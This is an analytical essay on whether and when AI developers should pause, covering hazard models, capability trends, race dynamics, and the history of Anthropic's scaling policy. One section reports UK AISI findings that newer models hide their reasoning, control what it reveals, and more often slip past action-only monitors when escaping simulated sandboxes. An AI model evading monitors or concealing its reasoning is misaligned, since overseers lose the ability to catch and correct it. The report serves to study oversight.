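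Part of the danger is "state hazard", which comes from the existence of an AI system of a given capability. Every extra month gives the system more chances to escape control. The rest is "step hazard", which comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Step hazard depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. Gan compares the two to climbing a mountain, where both the days spent high up and the climbing itself are dangerous.

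If safety research achieved nothing, going slower would increase the risk, because developers would still take every step and would spend longer with each dangerous system. In one of Gan's examples, a rule cuts capability research from 50% of a company's computing power to 7.7%, which stretches the period from 18 months to 30. If the company learns nothing about safety in that time, the chance of catastrophe rises by about five percentage points.

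### The value of a month

Gan adds up the hazard of each month to get a cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75% chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. A short pause saves, for each month it lasts,

*m* × *A* − *w*,

where *A* is the cumulative hazard still ahead, *m* is the rate at which a month of safety research reduces it, and *w* is the hazard of spending another month with the current AI.

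At the start of the period, *m* is 0.086 and *A* is 1.386, so a month of research removes about 0.119. The first AI in the period is not very dangerous yet, so waiting adds only 0.002. The net reduction of 0.117 lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. A 12-month pause would lower it to 40%.

The value of an extra month falls as AI improves and turns negative at month 15.9. Gan's equations imply that about two-thirds of the danger is still ahead at that point, so a month of research would still remove about 0.08. But the current AI is about 35 times as dangerous as the first one, and keeping it for another month also adds about 0.08. In this scenario, capability rises slowly for a year, then covers the upper half of its range in the last three months.

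A company can get more out of a pause by moving its computing power from capability research to safety. The table compares three ways of using that computing power.

| What the company does during the pause | Speed of safety learning | Saved by a month at the start | When pausing stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps safety research at its usual share | Normal | 0.117 | Month 15.9 |
| Moves capability research's share to safety | 2.16 times normal | 0.255 | Month 16.7 |
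| Gives all its computing power to customers | Half of normal | About 0.057 | Month 14.8 |

In the second case, safety research gets 11 times as much computing power but produces only about twice as much knowledge. Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power, because researchers get it from things like studying AI already in use. The other half has diminishing returns.

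The danger of a late pause depends on what happens to the strongest AI during the pause. Gan assumes that it stays in use. A company that locked it away could pause late at much less risk. Bostrom's advice to pause late assumes that developers keep the system under control and do not yet deploy it widely.

### A guess about safety research

Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so Gan based the rate of safety progress, 0.117, on a judgment by the AI Futures Project. The group had judged that a system of outside assessors and government limits could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated that system as a 12-month pause and chose the rate that would give the same result. The equation therefore only restates the group's judgment month by month, and the 0.117 is not evidence that a pause would work.

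Someone who thinks the danger is smaller will expect a pause to help less. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 5%, the median researcher's estimate in 2023, and safety research worked equally well, a month's pause at the start would lower that chance by only about 0.4 percentage points. The date when pausing stops helping would stay the same, because the danger of waiting would shrink in the same proportion.

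Gan also makes the important assumptions that state and step hazard are equally large at full speed, that safety research is equally productive throughout, and that what researchers learn from early systems fully protects people from later ones. Gan further assumes that the danger ends with the period, perhaps because AI that is still under control can help to align its successors.

Gan also tested ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works. A year-long pause that moved computing power into safety early on lowered the chance of catastrophe in all of them, by 21 to 68 percentage points. A rule that made companies do their research with older AI was much less reliable. Its effect ranged from a 36-point fall to a 12-point rise. Amodei's proposed waiting period is a rule of this kind, though he proposes a lag of two or three months and Gan's main scenario uses 21. Such a rule slows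 development most near the end, when the AI in use is most dangerous.

Even an extra year might be too short if safety research goes slowly. If a government wanted to keep the risk below about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times by the end of the period. With all the computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work would take about 17 months. The companies have at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that Gan assumes a rival needs to catch up. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the limit and the deadline.

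Gan describes a plan that works if the figure is at least 69%. A company would spend the first year only on safety research, then develop AI at the original pace while putting all its spare computing power into safety. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. But customers would get nothing for 30 months, and a company that depends on their money would find that very hard to accept.

A regulator would therefore want to know how productive safety research is before promising anything. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how the company divides its computing power, how much of its research AI does, and how well people oversee its agents. Those figures would show outsiders how much effort goes into safety, but not how much protection that effort provides.

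### Whether safety research needs the newest models

If safety research is equally productive throughout, the best time to begin a 12-month pause is immediately. If stronger AI makes the research more productive, as Bostrom expects, waiting could be better. Gan tests this by letting productivity triple over the period. Gan also allows for the possibility that half of what researchers learn at the start no longer works by the end.

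| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to begin | Chance of catastrophe if the pause begins immediately | Chance if it begins in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when stronger AI helps safety research a lot and early findings go out of date. Even then, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about three percentage points. So people who want to wait have to show both that safety research goes better with newer models and that work on today's models will be of little use later.

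Amodei argues that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan finds this encouraging but notes that it doesn't give regulators a figure to plan with. It also doesn't show that the next models will bring a similar improvement.

AI still seems weak at some of the judgment that safety research needs. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

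Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a computer can check them. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can do this. Much capability research is programming. Safety research includes plenty of programming too, but someone also has to decide what could go wrong and whether to trust a reassuring result.

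If this pattern continues, stronger AI will speed up capability research more than safety research. Delaying a pause until AI assistants improve would then help less, because human judgment would be what limits safety research, and an earlier pause would give people more time to use it. The argument for delay would become much stronger if new models became good at this kind of judgment.

### How fast capabilities are moving

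METR measures progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. At this rate, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year. It would grow about 9% during Anthropic's 14-day wait and about 80% during a 90-day wait.

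The doubling time is more certain than the time horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which at the current pace is only about four months of progress.

Some doublings of AI time horizons can be harder than others, even when the doubling time is steady. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

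Naam (2026) raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with the length of tasks that AI completes in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If AI improved as fast at real work as it does on METR's tasks, a 33-fold gap would mean that real work lagged by about 18 months. But Naam finds that the length of tasks AI completed inside OpenAI grew more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October.

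METR has also looked directly at research inside Anthropic, and thinks AI doing AI research probably caused most of the roughly twofold speed-up there. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives METR's uncertainty range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times, and adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Public models also give an incomplete picture. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic has three unreleased models from August, September and November, and that the November model is significantly more capable than Anthropic's best public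 model.

The faster AI improves, the riskier it is to plan a late pause. In Gan's scenario, a company that wants to stop just before month 16 has to recognise a dangerous point only weeks away, and it would miss that point if its measurement of AI's capability were off by four months. Naam's figures suggest there may be more time. If AI is still far from automating research, a one-year pause now could use up a company's or country's lead before the most dangerous period begins.

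### Models that are harder to oversee

During a pause, people still have to watch the AI systems they already have. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release and checks how easily a monitor could catch them doing something undesirable. The monitor is usually another AI model that reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

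AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. AISI thinks no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

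These findings are mostly a reason to pause sooner. If newer models are harder to catch, each month spent with them is more dangerous, and pausing stops helping earlier. As models write down less of their thinking, investigators also lose the kind of evidence that METR used after the Hugging Face attack.

One argument for waiting is that some current work will be wasted, since a method that depends on reading a model's reasoning may be of little use in a year. In Gan's scenario, though, losing half of all early knowledge moves the best time to start a pause by only about two months, unless later research is also much more productive. Researchers could also spend an early pause developing methods that don't depend on written reasoning.

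AISI's results support the claim that someone must examine the newest models, because tests of older ones would have missed these changes. But AISI examines them without building any models itself, and embedded evaluators could do the same.

### The overhang objection

Some opponents of a pause think it would only create problems for later, because chips and ideas would accumulate and developers could use them all as soon as it ended. This stored capacity for rapid progress is called an overhang, and it is one way Bostrom thinks a pause could backfire.

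In Gan's model, a company's computing power doubles every six months, so a company that pauses for a year comes back with four times as much. If it then goes back to working as it did before, it gets through the 18-month period in just over 11 months. The 12-month pause therefore delays the end of the period by only about five months.

In Gan's model, the faster progress after a pause makes the world a little safer. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if safety researchers learn nothing, because the company later spends less time with each dangerous AI. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk. The benefit of an early pause depends on a big jump in capability being no more dangerous when it happens quickly, but people who worry about an overhang think a quick jump is more dangerous. Gan acknowledges that if rushing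 makes each step more dangerous, the catch-up could add risk.

After a year's pause, a company could also develop AI at the original pace using only 12.5% of its computing power for capability research, instead of 50%, and put the rest into safety. The growth in computing power would then make the pause more useful, provided that rivals or investors did not force the company to go faster.

How much the chips matter depends on what has driven progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent capability growth to better algorithms. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that many used far fewer, according to 机器之心.

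Extra hardware has contributed less to progress than many people thought, which makes an overhang of chips less worrying but an overhang of ideas more so. A ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations would not have covered most of this year's Claude models. A lower limit might cover them, but researchers could keep finding better algorithms during the ban and use them all when it ended.

Limits on computing power can still slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that research at Anthropic sped up about twofold without hitting such a limit, even though computing power was not growing any faster. He thinks a shortage could still slow research later. A cap on the total computing power a company uses for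 research would therefore be harder to get around than a cap on the size of each training run.

Chips and ideas can also make each other more valuable. Many algorithms help only a little in small training runs but much more in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large one four times as efficient. Researchers who discovered it during a freeze on computing power would get most of the benefit when the freeze ended. Davidson guesses that this effect has only slightly inflated the usual estimates of algorithmic progress, so the jump in efficiency at the end of a freeze might be modest.

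The objection therefore threatens some kinds of pause much more than others.

| Kind of pause | What builds up | When progress could jump |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on only the largest training runs | Chips and ideas | When the ban ends |
| One company stops capability research | Its own chips, and ideas from rivals | When it resumes, if it uses all its chips for capabilities |
| A wait of 14 to 90 days before a new model helps with research | Very little | Probably never, because other research continues |
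| The shared limit on capability in *AI 2040* | Chips and ideas | If the deal collapses |
| The draft treaty's ban on training, research and better chips | More chips of existing kinds, and ideas from secret projects | If the treaty collapses or governments lift the ban all at once |

A limit on what AI can do, rather than on how many chips it uses, would cover progress from both chips and algorithms. In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. A company couldn't get around such a limit with better algorithms, because those lower the loss too.

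Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out drawbacks. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code, does not affect pretraining loss, so a company that had reached the limit could still use it to make its models more capable. The company could also save its best pretraining ideas for when the limit rose. If the limit rose in small steps, though, each step would release only a small part of the overhang, and people could check the new models before the next step.

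## Whether a safety-minded company calms the race or speeds it up

A safety-minded company that joins the race lowers the overall risk only if making a safer leader more likely reduces the risk by more than the faster race increases it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ordinary leader would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful leader a 10% chance. If the company's entry makes a careful leader 20 percentage points more likely, that lowers the risk by 2 points. If the added competition also raises the risk by 3 points, the overall risk is 1 point higher than if the company had stayed out.

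If the company affected only who leads, it would have to raise the chance of a careful leader by 30 percentage points to break even. It would raise that chance by roughly this much if it became one of three evenly matched contenders and the other two were careless. Rivals may also copy its precautions. In the example, joining is worthwhile if the copying lowers the risk by more than 1 percentage point.

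*My understanding of Anthropic strategy* mentions an argument that the benefit of Anthropic's safety research rises and falls with the harm Anthropic does by contributing to the race. If language models turn out not to lead to superintelligence, safety research on them is less useful, but Anthropic's contribution to the race also does less harm. The argument fails if the uncertainty is about how hard alignment is. If alignment is too hard for anyone's methods, the safety research achieves little and the faster race still does its full harm.

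### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

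A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1, it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and nobody knows how capable any of them is. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

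*s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*),

so the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*e* × *n*), or zero if *µ* is at least *e* × *n*. More teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely.

The table uses the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* with *µ* = 2, which means differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution. The percentages are chances of disaster in an imaginary race, so only the comparisons between them are of interest.

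| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capability usually makes the race more dangerous, because teams that know they are weak, or only narrowly ahead, take fewer precautions in order to win. But teams that know only their own capability take more risk than teams that know everyone's when capability matters little and enmity is low. Extra teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because only weak teams then take fewer precautions, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

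None of these teams cares about safety for its own sake. A team with no enmity would take every precaution, but this would lower its score by a full point, so it would often lose to a team that took fewer. The model therefore supports one part of Anthropic's reasoning, that a careful company can make a difference by winning only if it is unusually capable. But the model has no race to the top, because no team's precautions make another team safer, and it leaves out the possibility that an extra team makes AI arrive sooner.

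### Whether shared danger slows companies down

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a disaster that would kill everyone doesn't give companies a reason to hold back. If the disaster would hit a company whether it or its rival went first, it doesn't affect the company's decision about whether to go first, so the companies race however terrible the disaster would be. This is the "coming anyway" argument in mathematical form, and it depends on the rival going ahead regardless.

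In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that care only about profit and can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe. If the leading company goes above that level, a disaster could end both companies' profits. When the danger of exceeding the safe level is low, the companies race. When it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and they hold back. In between, either racing or holding back can sustain itself, so the outcome depends largely on what each company expects the other to do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues similarly that self-interest could lead two countries to accept a moratorium.

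Under these assumptions, a safety-minded company could calm the race by convincing its rivals that the danger is high. Its safety research could either calm the race or speed it up. Research that raises the safe level faster makes mutual restraint easier to sustain, but research that makes it less dangerous to exceed that level makes racing more attractive.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company can hide its progress, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing more about rivals usually makes the race more dangerous, because teams choose their precautions once and can't react later. Real companies can react, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer result is more relevant to a slowdown. Their result is also a reason to worry about the powerful models companies now keep private.

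In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate the effect of an extra company. Here, the 18-month period and 75% chance of catastrophe from Gan's model of pauses result from a race between three companies, in which the winner gains a commercial prize. A company that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but considers only the threat to its own stake, so it goes faster than would be best for the companies as a group.

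| Companies | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under the common rule that suits them best | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The third company adds 22 percentage points to the risk. Gan assumes that the total danger at any given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies, so the entire increase comes from the incentive to go faster. If each extra company also brings its own danger, each may slow down a little as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. These figures are illustrative, because Gan chose the strength of the competition to make three companies race at the assumed speed.

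In this model, restraint by one of the three companies reduces the risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule would. If one company almost stops capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%, still above the 53% in a race between two companies. The world therefore gains nothing from a third company that joins and then holds back, because the other two never get its safety methods.

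Gan also considers what happens if all three companies raise the share of computing power they each give to safety research from 5% to 25%. The risk falls from 75% to about 54%. But because racing has become less dangerous, the companies also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, which undoes some of the benefit. The race to the top could therefore spread good safety practices and still lead the companies to speed up.

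In Gan's model, companies would slow to the pace of the common rule if all of them published every capability discovery immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. Publishing discoveries is different from telling rivals who is winning while keeping the discoveries secret. In practice, companies would delay publication or keep some research private, and foreign rivals would also read whatever was published.

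There is a little evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. Their choices followed their position and their rivals' actions rather than the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. Company boards may behave differently from players in a game, but the result suggests that a careful company could make its rivals more reckless by taking the lead, and might become less careful itself if it fell behind.

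### The companies that choose to go ahead

Even if every developer wanted only what was best for humanity, the most optimistic one could decide the outcome for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a project would do more harm than good, and each of *N* developers independently has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. The probability that at least one goes ahead is

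1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If five developers each have a 20% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, at least one will do so 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). If they followed a majority vote instead, they would go ahead by mistake only 6% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to a pause that works only if everyone joins. If the pause is a good idea and each of the five has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the pause has a 67% chance of failing.

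In practice, AI companies' errors are correlated, because their heads have read the same research and several of them have worked together. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance of wrongly going ahead would be 20%, and voting would not reduce it. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that a project's value doesn't depend on who carries it out, which a safety-minded company denies. The curse therefore applies most directly to whoever starts a race. A company that joins later has to decide whether its participation helps, though it can be too optimistic about that as well.

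The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the effort to build the atomic bomb for the same reason as a safety-minded AI developer: he feared that somebody worse would get there first. In 1939 he realised that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and decided to tell no one. He changed his mind when war broke out because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and he set off the British bomb project by confiding in colleagues. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb.

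Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who can act alone should allow for the unilateralist's curse, for example by going ahead only if a project looks clearly good rather than slightly good. They also warn that a vote among those able to carry out a project can exclude people who never developed the means because they thought it was a bad idea. For example, asking only the heads of frontier companies whether to build superintelligence would leave out everyone who declined to start such a company because it seemed too dangerous.

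The leaders of safety-minded companies don't necessarily report unusually low risks. Amodei and Hubinger have both given higher figures than the median researcher, but they may be more optimistic about whether their company can help. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* describes a discussion of this with Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic. He and the writer agreed that it would matter a great deal whether there was a 15% chance that aligning superintelligence would require a pause of ten years or more. Hatfield-Dodds put the chance at about 5%. The writer suspects that Anthropic's staff have biased reasons for such low figures, but admits that making a decisive case against them was harder than expected.

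People who expect alignment to take decades are unlikely to join a company that plans to solve it in a few years. Anthropic's staff would therefore be more optimistic than the field as a whole about how hard alignment is, even if none of them reasoned badly.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that acting without society's consent has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues accept that much progress came from dissidents whom their contemporaries opposed, and that whistleblowers often act alone. But humanity survived all its past mistakes, so history is a poor guide to how often people should risk extinction.

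### How each company led to the next

Concern about safety helped create three of the leading companies. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, was already warning that AI could cause human extinction. Google bought the company in 2014. In a May 2015 email that later became public in a lawsuit, Altman told Musk that people probably couldn't be stopped from developing AI and that, if so, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI that December.

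In its 2018 Charter, a statement of its principles, OpenAI recognised the danger of adding another competitor. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the company's fear of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. Armstrong and colleagues had recommended a similar remedy, that teams merge.

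People who distrusted the existing AI developers have repeatedly founded new ones. Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 to put more emphasis on safety. Elon Musk started his own AI company in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

OpenAI's founding is the clearest case of safety fears adding a competitor, because Altman stated the reason in his email. Altman has also credited Yudkowsky, who wanted to warn people about AI, with helping DeepMind get funding and with being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. This is Altman's opinion, and he may have enjoyed the irony, but he was present for at least one of these events.

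It is harder to say how much sooner AI arrived as a result. Before they founded Anthropic, Amodei and several colleagues worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. They also published research on scaling laws, showing that language models improve predictably as their size, training data and computing power increase. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up its models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so it would have time to make them safe.

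The journalist Karen Hao concludes in her history of OpenAI that no other company would have spent so much on giant language models at the time. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, but fully committed to such models only after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Chinese companies also waited until then to invest heavily. If Hao is right, the boom would not have happened in the early 2020s without OpenAI. Others would probably have tried the same approach eventually, since computing power was getting cheaper and the transformer was public. OpenAI therefore more plausibly sped the technology up by a few years than made it possible.

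The evidence that Anthropic sped up the race is more specific. Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. But Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's executives heard Anthropic was developing a chatbot and hurried to release ChatGPT first. So Anthropic may have helped start the commercial race while holding its own model back. OpenAI was already preparing to release GPT-4, which suggests that the rumour brought the boom forward by months rather than years.

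If Anthropic's founders had not started the company, they would probably have gone on building models at OpenAI or elsewhere. Anthropic therefore added less talent to the race than its size suggests, but it did add a rival. In Gan's model, the number of rivals is what makes companies go faster.

### How far Anthropic's scaling policy spread

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the best test so far of whether rivals copy good practices. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards required at each. Anthropic promised that if a model's capabilities got ahead of the company's safeguards, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up.

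OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both followed the same basic plan of testing models for dangerous capabilities and tightening safeguards when a model reached a threshold. That month, 16 companies at the Seoul summit, including Meta and Musk's xAI, promised to publish similar policies. Meta published one in February 2025, and xAI released a draft.

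The versions differed most in what they required a company to do. OpenAI's first version was about as firm as Anthropic's. OpenAI would rate risks as low, medium, high or critical, and would not release a model still rated high after safeguards, or continue developing one still rated critical. DeepMind's first version described the capabilities DeepMind would look for and possible safeguards, but was less definite about which safeguards each capability would require. DeepMind called the framework exploratory and aimed to implement it by early 2025.

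Loopholes in safety policies have also spread. In 2024 Anthropic added a note to its policy that it might lower its requirements if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its own requirements in similar circumstances. If each company may relax its rules when another does, the least careful company can lead the rest to lower their standards.

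Anthropic had help in spreading the idea. METR, then called ARC Evals, had worked on it and urged every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. The British government also asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. OpenAI and DeepMind already employed people who studied catastrophic risks, so they would probably have published something before long. Anthropic's example most plausibly affected the timing and form of their policies. The promise at Seoul is a more direct explanation for Meta's and xAI's policies.

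Even CA23 thinks Anthropic has probably made some competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been. It is less certain that this has made AI much safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have adopted common safety measures but finds limited evidence of how well they work over the long term.

Anthropic's practice of embedding evaluators may be spreading in a weaker form. On 29 September 2026, less than three weeks after Amodei announced the practice, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, the Accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. It does not require companies to publish the audits, whereas Anthropic's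 evaluators can publish their findings. Even without Anthropic's example, the government might have wanted outside audits after the attack on Hugging Face.

The Accord also sets no limit on speed. Companies have been much more willing to copy tests and audits than to accept delays, which is what we would expect if rivals mainly copy practices that require little sacrifice.

### How long the leads are

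CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead it can use. Amodei thinks the gap between American companies is usually about a few months at most. Either would give Anthropic far less than the extra year or two he hopes for.

Outsiders can't measure a one-month lead precisely. At the pace METR reports, AI time horizons grow by about a fifth in a month, so which of two companies appears ahead could depend on the tasks tested. Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models, so only the companies, or evaluators inside them, could know who is ahead.

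*Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* expresses doubt that Anthropic can get any lead over more dangerous developers. It also predicts a period when a training run might be dangerous but nobody wants to fall behind rivals who are still training. A company would then have to find harmless work for all its capability researchers just when stopping their usual work seemed most likely to put it behind.

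Falling behind by a month might hurt a company less than its executives fear. In Gan's model, each month of head start improves a company's odds against a given rival by only about 8%. If three companies were level and one paused for a month, its chance of winning the commercial prize would fall from 33% to just under 32%. But Gan chose the 8% figure to fit an assumed racing speed, and nobody has measured it. If the first company to automate AI research could keep widening its lead, a month would matter far more, and rivals would have much more reason to race.

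## How safety-minded developers have behaved under pressure

A lead in AI development helps safety only if the company that holds it will give some of it up. Executives at safety-minded companies say they would, and the best evidence is what they have done when safety required a sacrifice. The useful facts in each case are what the company promised, what it would have lost by keeping the promise, and what it did. Keeping a promise shows very little if the company loses nothing by it. Changes in wording also matter, because a company can rewrite a promise before keeping it would require a sacrifice.

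### Anthropic's promise to pause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures".

The policy has had nine versions. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the main differences.

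| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Commits Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps that commitment, but makes the required safeguards less specific |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer requires security against theft by sophisticated insiders |
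| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaces the commitment to pause with narrower ones, and adds regular risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Adds that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks it should |
| 3.2 and 3.3 | April and May 2026 | Give the trust that helps oversee Anthropic a say over outside reviewers, and revise a threshold for biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Counts AI research as automated only if overall progress speeds up |

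In 2024 Anthropic published a list of its own lapses under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk, and outsiders would probably never have learned of them otherwise. It also extended the permitted gap between tests from three months to six, because the shorter gap had led to rushed work.

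The change in May 2025 looks worse. Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covered, and eight days later it released the first model that had to meet that standard. Anthropic said that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That may be true, but a company that expected to fail the original standard would have made the same change.

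Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a major change from earlier versions. It separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, it was much harder than the company had expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models come out before such trials finish. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research institute RAND had judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable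 state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

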